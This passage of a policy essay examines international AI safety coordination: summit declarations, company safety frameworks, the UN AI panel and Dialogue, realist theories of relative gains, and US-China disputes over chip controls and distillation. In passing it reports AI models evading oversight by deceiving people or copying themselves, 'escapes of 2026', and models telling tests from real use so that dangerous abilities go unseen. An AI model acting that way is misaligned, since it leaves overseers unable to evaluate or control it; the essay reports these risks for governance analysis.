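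| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with companies | Yes | No | Test models before and after release |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Cooperate through AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work out when risks become severe |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |

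The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which both the United States and China endorsed, warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies at home, "recognising our approaches may differ". This is very loose coordination, and the only date they set was for another meeting in 2024.

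On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China met company leaders and agreed on more specific plans. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments accepted a growing role in the external testing of models for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, as far as security allowed, and to work with governments that had "aligned interests".

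Governments were slow to gain access to the models. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had not done so for the British institute, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access has since improved, at least in the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. American companies can still decline, because the executive order of June 2026 offers a voluntary framework for early access and rules out mandatory licensing.

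The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul were the same ones that had met without China at Bletchley. China held back from signing but did not rule out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Safety was now one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

The ministers at Seoul described the dangers more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had. In the text published by the Australian government, they named two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: helping non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris, but the statement from that summit contains no thresholds.

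France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. China signed the statement this time, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and inadequate on national security. The United States objected on more basic grounds, with Vice-President JD Vance telling the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warning against excessive regulation. The statement therefore lacked the support of the country with the most powerful developers and of Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

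India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit, but ministers also discussed safety in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records one such session, run by an outside group, AI Safety Connect. Singapore's Josephine Teo said that small states could not dictate rules for systems developed elsewhere, but could turn scientific knowledge into policy and help make national standards compatible. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards are not put into practice unless a country has an agency able to enforce them. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, wanted shared reporting of AI incidents, which might grow into an international response centre.

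Gobind's warning supports the case for negotiation between governments, but it also shows that many of them are far from being able to use their authority. He was describing South-East Asia, where Malaysia had helped set up a regional AI safety network in 2025. The series continues in Switzerland in 2027.

The summits' subject has changed, though less than their names suggest. The governments at Bletchley had also praised the "transformative opportunities" of AI, and when a summit includes more countries, more of the discussion will come from those that want access to the technology. The shift extends beyond the summits. The Seoul signatories promised to support the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, which came from the G7 group of rich democracies. When G7 leaders met at Évian in France in June 2026, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. Later that month the United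 States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth approach" to AI.

### What became of the company promises

Companies made the firmest promise at Seoul. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, South Korea's Samsung, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and the threshold at which they become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the Paris summit. Bengio welcomed the voluntary commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied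 by other regulatory measures".

Many companies missed the deadline or met it only in part. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 had failed to keep at least one component of the promise, naming Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) in the Journal of Cyber Policy.

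Four more companies later joined, making 20 signatories, and the number with published frameworks rose to 12, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The eight exceptions, as of November 2025, included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The others were Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates, and two partial cases, IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

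Publishing a framework does not show that it would restrain anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, that of the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since other industries have had decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could do much better without developing new practices.

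The frameworks are weakest in the areas that matter most to the Seoul promise. No company scored as much as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and it is hard to show that a developer has exceeded a limit it has not defined. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues scored the documents, not the companies' conduct, which may be better or worse than the frameworks require.

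The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model.

Legislators have since given some of these documents legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A Californian law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This is the best evidence in the summits' favour,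 but it is weaker because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, which helped to spread the practice.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The summits have always been selective, whereas the United Nations offers a forum open to all its member states. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly established both the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's scientific panel. This fulfilled a commitment governments made in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society groups.

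Delegates discussed the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries that have it and those that don't, its safety, and human rights and oversight. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Tammsaar, described it as the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. The Dialogue cannot make rules for developers.

The United States sent a working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's speaker, the senior Commission official Roberto Viola, called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. A working-level delegation can listen and put its government's position on record, but it is poorly suited to negotiating an agreement about the most powerful American companies.

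Six months of UN consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the results can't be treated as an opinion poll, but the split matters a good deal for the argument about who should lead.

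In one way, this result supports governments' claim to lead. If scientists and campaigners had written the agenda alone, they would probably have put safety at the top and missed what most states wanted. Some people who discussed the Geneva meeting with Tanner and colleagues saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. But the same result is awkward for anyone who wants governments to lead on *safety*, because it suggests that most of them came for other reasons.

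The two aims overlap. At New Delhi, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that developing countries need early help from richer countries and companies to build safety into their AI systems from the design stage. A country where nobody can test AI models cannot enforce rules about them. An obvious bargain, which scientists in rich countries might welcome, would give poorer states training and access in return for supporting common safety rules. But the states with the most to offer would have to want this bargain, and the American delegation went to New Delhi to discuss AI adoption.

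The Dialogue may also not last long enough to produce an agreement. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the members of the scientific panel serve until 2029. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel could still be writing annual reports after the forum meant to discuss them has closed. A government that dislikes a proposal could wait for the mandate to expire, and if states made promises in New York, they would need another forum to check whether those promises were kept. Renewal is possible, since the May session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, but negotiating it will leave less time for AI.

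### Slow, or stuck?

Governments have the authority to bind developers and one another, but their international talks on AI safety have mostly produced non-binding texts. The record also suggests a trade-off between how many states take part and how much they can agree on. The governments at Bletchley got China to sign by promising very little, while the smaller group that met without China was able to say more about testing. At the UN, where every state has a seat, talks have so far produced only discussion.

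Chatham House argued for exchanges among scientists in 2024, but in a later analysis it is pessimistic about governments, calling cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions. It attributes this partly to the rivalry between the United States and China, but also gives reasons that would apply without that rivalry. The UN works by consensus, so negotiators tend to settle on whatever the least willing state will accept, and most international institutions cannot enforce anything against a powerful state or company.

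Regulators are also short of money and knowledge. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Officials depend on developers for information about the models they are supposed to judge. Legal authority is of limited use to inspectors who don't understand what they are inspecting, which is one reason governments need scientists even if governments lead.

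Defenders of negotiation reply that binding agreements always take a long time to reach. Governments first agree that a problem exists, then on how to describe it, and only later on duties. The EU took years to negotiate its AI Act, which is now law. The company frameworks also fit this account. They began as voluntary documents, spread through a pledge at the Seoul summit, and within about 18 months were part of the law in Europe and California. On this view, it was too early in 2024 to dismiss the Seoul commitments because they were voluntary.

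The reply is sound but limited, because the law that followed the Seoul summit was domestic or European. California can bind companies that operate there without China's agreement, and EU members had shared courts and institutions long before they regulated AI. Neither case shows that rival governments can bind each other. Even European law can be delayed, as when the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

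The slow route also assumes that AI will not change much in the meantime. According to the UN panel's figures, the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, it would have doubled about four to seven times in the 27 months from Bletchley to New Delhi. Over the same period, governments shifted towards discussing other topics instead of moving from agreement on a danger to agreement on duties.

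Chatham House thinks a durable system may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has plainly become worse than cooperating. The escapes of 2026 were an early test of this idea, and led to a voluntary accord in Washington, a suggestion from a Canadian minister, and the scientists' letter. Incident reporting looks like the easiest place for governments to begin, since Cormann, Solomon and the 420 signatories have all proposed some version of it. The signatories did not say what should happen to a company or state that failed to disclose an incident.

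## The case that rivalry shapes both channels

A government that hid a serious AI accident from an international register would gain an advantage over rivals that reported theirs. Diplomats and scientists could both write good rules for such a register, but states would decide whether to follow them. On a more sceptical view of cooperation, the choice between scientific and intergovernmental channels therefore matters little, because competition between states limits both.

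The view comes from realism, a school of international relations theory. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state can hurt the others to some degree, that none can be certain what another intends, and that all of them want to survive and plan accordingly. He concludes that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to become stronger than their rivals. International institutions then mostly reflect the distribution of power, because the strongest states create and shape them to keep or enlarge their share of power. Mearsheimer accepts that NATO played a role in preventing a third world war, but he sees it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credits the balance of power with keeping Europe stable.

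Mearsheimer was writing about institutions that states set up. His argument extends easily to scientists, because governments can refuse them the visas, computing power and permission to share results that they need. He was also unconvinced by "critical theory", whose supporters believe that intellectuals can transform international politics by changing how people think and talk about it.

### Why a state might refuse a good deal

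Mearsheimer names two obstacles to cooperation. States fear that the other side will cheat, especially in military matters, where successful cheating can quickly bring an advantage. They also care about relative gains, meaning how much they get from a deal compared with their rival. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the best-known statement of this second argument, Grieco (1988) held that a state will turn down an arrangement that would benefit it greatly if it expects its partners to benefit more.

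Some arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a state values a deal as follows:

value = own gain − k × rival's gain

The weight k measures how much the state minds its rival's success. In the table k is 0.4, and all the numbers are invented.

| Own gain | Rival's gain | Value to the state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Cooperate |
| 5 | 15 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Refuse |
| 8 | 12 | 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 | Cooperate |

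The state gains 5 from each of the first two deals, but refuses the second because its rival would gain three times as much. The second deal might be a shared method for controlling AI agents. It could be worth 5 to a country that already has decent controls, and 15 to one that has been holding back its best models because it lacks them.

The third deal divides the same total of 20 more evenly, and the state accepts it. The rival should accept it too, since with the same k it values the deal at 8.8. So rivals can sometimes rescue a deal by changing how they share the benefits. Mearsheimer agrees that rivals can cooperate when a deal roughly matches their relative power and addresses the risk of cheating, and he cites Cold War arms control agreements as an example.

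The result also depends on the formula. Grieco subtracted k times the *gap* between the two gains, not k times the rival's whole gain. With his version, the second deal is worth 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 1, and the state cooperates after all. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that this formula allows some deals that Grieco's verbal argument would rule out. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies, but nobody can observe k directly, so it is tempting to choose a value afterwards that fits whatever the states did.

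Even a high k may only slow cooperation. Ichiro Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiation"), simulated two governments that choose negotiators and bargain repeatedly. When they gave no weight to each other's gains, they got most of the way to the best joint outcome in one round. At a weight of 0.9, they needed about ten rounds to get as far, partly because they began by choosing much tougher negotiators. At a weight of 1, they made no progress. Ebina also found that governments with a high weight gain less from each new round, so they have less reason to keep negotiating even though they need more rounds.

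### More states, or a shared danger

The formula above comes from *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991), which disputes Grieco's conclusion. Snidal argues that concern with relative gains is a real obstacle to cooperation between two states, but a much weaker one when more states are involved. If a state has nine equally important rivals and spreads its k of 0.4 evenly among them, it gives each a weight of about 0.04. A deal that brings the state 5 and one rival 15 is then worth about 4.3, and refusing it would mean losing ground to the other eight rivals to hold back one.

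In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with another proof that did not depend on those assumptions.

This dispute matters less for AI than it might, because two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Snidal himself expected relative gains to affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. Bringing in more countries may reduce concern about relative gains but increase concern about cheating. Lieshout argues that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for its members to notice when one of them fails to do its part.

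A better reply to the realists is that refusing a deal can leave a state worse off. Lieshout points out that a state may resent how much a partner would gain from an alliance but still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the example, refusing was worth zero. If each country would lose 10 in an AI disaster without cooperation, refusing is instead worth −10 + 4 = −6, and the unequal deal, at −1, is the better choice.

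However, the danger has to threaten both countries to a similar degree. If the state would lose 10 in the disaster and its rival would lose 30, refusing is worth −10 + 12 = 2 to the state, and a sufficiently ruthless government would rather risk the disaster. The government also has to believe the danger is real.

Scientists can change a government's estimate of how bad a disaster would be and whom it would hurt. Negotiators can divide the benefits differently and arrange inspections that make cheating harder. These possibilities weaken the realist claim that the choice of channel hardly matters, though realists can fairly reply that governments still choose which scientists to believe.

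### What each side suspects

American officials worry that talks will slow the country that is ahead. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews. If a limit applies equally to both countries, the one that is ahead may feel it has more to lose.

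They also worry that contact leaks knowledge. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) gives them some grounds for this. It reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Although that leak came from commercial products rather than a safety dialogue, an official who has read the article will probably be more wary of sending American experts to Shanghai.

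China suspects that safety is a pretext for containment. From Beijing's perspective, the United States is asking for restraint when it already has the best models and most of the chips, and is trying to stop China from buying more chips. A limit on the most capable systems would keep China roughly as far behind as it is now. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that because the Chinese copy American models "they can never get ahead of us", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Such remarks make it harder to persuade a Chinese official that the United States wants only to prevent accidents.

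Both suspicions could be partly right. A rule can make the world safer and also protect the leader's position, and a government can propose it for both reasons.

### Safe for whom?

The American and Chinese governments would have trouble agreeing on a safety rule even if they trusted each other, because they define safety differently. China's official idea of AI risk includes threats to sovereignty and social stability, as Chatham House noted in its case for the scientific channel, whereas Western governments start from individual rights. A chatbot that freely discussed how to organise a protest might pass an American safety test and fail a Chinese one, though a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent ought to fail both.

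Chatham House expects that states will never fully agree on one definition, partly for political reasons and partly because standards have to change as the technology does. It does not think this rules out cooperation. The nerve-agent case suggests that rivals can agree on particular dangers without sharing a theory of safety, which may be one reason the scientists' red lines concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

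The differences in method may also matter less than they appear to. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The researchers found the bodies converging on similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and cooperation on security, although they had expected divisions along geopolitical lines. On transparency, for instance, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve the use of AI, while the South-East Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. Turbov calls such arrangements functionally equivalent, meaning governments can accept each other's rules without making them identical.

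This evidence is useful, but it mostly concerns ordinary AI regulation. It is much easier for governments to agree that automated decisions should be accountable than to let a rival inspect their most capable models.

### Chips and distillation

American export controls on advanced chips are the clearest case of a government acting on relative gains. American companies lose sales, and the US government accepts the loss because it expects China to lose more. In the formula, a policy under which a state loses 2 and its rival loses 10 is worth −2 + 4 = 2 to that state.

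Distillation gives China's developers a partial way round the chip controls. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It can gain some of the stronger model's abilities with less computing power and research of its own, which could weaken the controls. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too.

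On 8 September 2026 three American agencies formally accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from these models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxy services to get round geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions, bought in bulk, among teams of developers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

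The agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate research technique. They objected to its scale, to the breach of American companies' terms of use, and to the threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is a concern about relative gains rather than safety.

China's foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded by attributing the country's progress to "self-reliance" and urging Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, while also calling for more cooperation. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry did not address any of the allegations against particular companies. Six weeks earlier, the commerce ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That statement is slightly at odds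 with the claim of self-reliance, because it suggests that distillation is common practice.

The dispute over distillation could easily affect scientists. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to watch for unusual patterns of heavy use and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A Chinese university testing an American model for dangerous behaviour would also send it thousands of unusual questions. If the company mistook the test for distillation, the researchers might unknowingly publish findings based on altered answers.

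Still, Washington and Beijing agreed to open their official dialogue on AI less than three weeks after the accusation. Rivalry on this scale did not stop them from agreeing to talk, so a realist has to argue that it will limit what the talks achieve.

### Two clubs

Both powers have also been gathering partners. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese project that Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026; Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI technology and rare earths (Tanner and colleagues).

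| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Began | Founding agreement signed July 2026 | Declaration signed December 2025 |
| Form | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai | Non-binding declaration, coordinated by the US State Department |
| Signatories | 29 in July 2026 | 24 in June 2026 |
| Members include | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan | United States, EU, Germany, Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan |
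| Stated purpose | International cooperation and governance, so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair | Secure supply chains |

Mearsheimer has recently argued that the United States and China are building competing "bounded orders", according to India's World. The two groups fit that description fairly well. No EU country is a founding member of WAICO. To support the American group, the State Department invited bids in July 2026 for up to three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, beginning with a pilot at Panama's ports.

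But neither group is a closed bloc. Kazakhstan belongs to both, having joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing, which gave the organisation some standing beyond China's partners. The groups also serve different purposes, so a country can look to Pax Silica for secure chip supplies and to WAICO for a voice in AI governance.

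Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has yet produced much on safety. WAICO's founders list safety among their aims, but the organisation is only a few months old. Pax Silica's members are mainly trying to keep factories and data centres supplied.

### The countries outside

Governments in poorer countries complain instead that both channels serve a few powers. Chatham House found in 2024 that a handful of states, companies and well-known experts dominated high-level meetings on AI. It proposed bringing in more scientists, including from poorer countries, but the scientists' own meetings have been just as selective. Contributors to Singapore's 2026 exchange came from only 13 countries.

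African governments have asked to help shape AI policy, not just to be invited to discussions. In a 2022 declaration described by Turbov, the African Union demanded that Africans set out their own philosophy, ethics and policies for AI. In 2024 it called for global rules that "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". The UN's scientific panel gave this complaint some support in its first report, which found that countries are divided by unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as by unequal access to it.

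A realist would expect this, since institutions that mirror the distribution of power will neglect countries with little of it. Turbov thinks this view misses the influence that comes from hosting the talks. ASEAN deals separately with the United States on technical standards, with China on its governance initiative, and with India on infrastructure and skills, without choosing among them.

Competition between the United States and China can even help other countries, because each power wants partners. At Shanghai in July 2026, a Chinese planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation covering eight areas, including computing and security. A government that both powers want as a partner can ask for training, computing power or a say in the rules. It is much less likely to influence how a laboratory in California or Hangzhou tests its next model, which is the part of the problem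 safety researchers care about most.

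## The case for scientific panels appointed by governments

Governments can easily ignore a letter from professors because they never asked for it. Supporters of government-appointed scientific panels therefore want governments to commission the science. Governments would choose or nominate the experts, agree on the questions and promise to discuss the findings, but the experts would determine the findings.

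Scientific panels appointed by governments would join the scientific and intergovernmental channels. Scientists would get the access to officials that Haas thought experts need, and countries with few AI researchers would get an assessment they had helped commission. Any government could still reject the findings, but it would be somewhat less credible in calling a report foreign propaganda after its own nominee had reviewed the drafts. The risk is that governments will use their role in the process to remove findings they dislike.

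### What makes scientific advice useful

David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, examined why some scientific advice affects decisions and much of it doesn't. They concluded that the people who receive the advice have to see three qualities in it:

- Credibility: the evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound.
- Relevance, which they called "salience": the advice deals with a choice that somebody actually faces, and arrives in time.
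- Legitimacy: the process was fair and took account of the values and interests of the people affected.

Improving one of these usually makes the others worse. Pouget and colleagues describe how this happens with AI. A report based only on peer-reviewed papers is easier to defend, but it will miss recent research published before peer review and test results that companies keep private. Covering only the dangers of the most advanced systems makes the work quicker, but many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI and may decide that the report isn't meant for them. Involving those governments in the drafting would help, but it would slow the work and might weaken the findings.

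### The climate panel as a model

The usual model is the IPCC, in which governments and scientists take turns. In outline, a report goes through five steps:

1. Governments meet and agree on its scope and outline.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau that governments elect selects the authors.
3. The authors assess the published research and write the long report.
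4. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors respond.
5. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room, until they agree on it.

Tony Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the experts remain responsible for the scientific conclusions throughout. Oweke is a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

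The last step is tedious, but it gives the report much of its political influence, because a government that has approved a sentence about sea levels can't easily claim to be surprised by it in a negotiation. Pouget and colleagues think government involvement helps the IPCC's findings get into national and international policy. They also value the process itself, because delegates who have argued over a summary later work on the same subject at home and in other forums.

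Government-appointed panels have serious drawbacks. Oweke puts the length of an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Approving the science also does not bind a government permanently. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026 after decades of taking part in the IPCC.

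The UN also has bodies that give governments a lighter role. Governments on the biodiversity panel, IPBES, help set the scope of assessments and approve the summaries, usually in less detail. Authors can draw on government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as academic papers, and each assessment takes about three years. On UNSCEAR, which studies the effects of radiation, governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids discussing the technology's economic benefits. AI research, by contrast, is changing quickly, and many governments want to discuss AI's economic benefits above all.

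### The Carnegie proposal for two reports

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on assessing the risks of AI. Drawing on that discussion, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. They proposed two reports with different strengths.

| | UN report | Independent report |
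|---|---|---|
| Subject | A broad range of AI risks and benefits | Risks from the most advanced AI |
| Frequency | Every few years | At least once a year |
| Control of the text | Scientists and governments together | Independent scientists |
| Role of governments | Deep involvement, as in the IPCC | Limited, such as endorsing the questions |
| Main strength | Legitimacy | Speed and technical depth |

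The UN could formally request the independent report each year and use it as evidence, and the two bodies could share some advisers. But they would stay separate enough that a stalled UN negotiation could not delay the scientists. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change, set a precedent when the UN took it up without any formal link.

Finding a host for the independent report was harder. The network of AI safety institutes would have the expertise, but only a few friendly countries belonged to it. The OECD had long experience of producing annual technical reports but was seen as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but often depended on funding for individual projects.

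Morse, Trager and Lall's later *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) tried to combine the two roles in one UN body and balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Its recommendations included a council of 40 member states, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups of similar size.

Two reports now exist, but governments did not design them along these lines. They gave the UN panel a broad subject, as the Carnegie group wanted, but they also set an annual deadline and left the text to the scientists. Pouget and colleagues had advised against almost exactly this because they feared that a scientist-led UN report could dilute the discussion of AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

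### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments requested at Bletchley is the narrower of the two. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat. The report therefore still lacks the permanent international host that the Carnegie group recommended.

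More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a fuller draft to government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations for review. The government-nominated advisers could give "technical feedback only", which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which could comment on a report about their own products but could not decide what went into it.

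The new edition also had a narrower scope. It dealt with "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of the UN panel, whereas the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. One of its main findings was that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It made no policy recommendations but described a dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

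Governments had more freedom in presenting the report than in writing it. Two ministers told readers what they thought the findings were for, though neither changed a finding. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote a foreword about building trust and enabling adoption. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to fair access to computing power and data.

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the US, and Bengio confirmed that the US gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The previous edition named the US Department of Commerce. The department gave no public explanation for the change. Officials may have disliked the content, or they may simply have been avoiding international agreements.

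This did little practical harm, because the writers didn't need any government's permission to publish, and researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT still took part. Under IPCC rules, the American delegation could have held up the summary. Giving governments no say over the final text avoided that risk, but it also let the American government withdraw with almost no consequences.

### How governments built the UN panel

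The UN General Assembly established its AI panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, after a dispute about how much governments should influence it. Oweke writes that the developing countries' bloc wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

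Self-interest can explain both positions. Independence is a good principle, but it also suits the countries that already dominate AI research, because they can expect any panel of scientists to include people who share their outlook. Countries with few famous researchers may need their governments' help to have their views heard.

Neither group got everything it wanted. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq's delegate said on the day of the vote that the developing countries had shown "considerable flexibility", and Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

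Six months later the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (UN press release, February 2026). The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

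Other governments supported the panel while trying to shape it. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia because of his links to a state-owned bank. China's delegate tried to influence the questions the panel would take up, urging members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain's delegate wanted them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules, which would make anyone's influence on the panel easier to see.

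Despite the American objection, two of the panel's members are American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. China also has two members. According to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, the 40 members come from 37 countries.

### A report without recommendations

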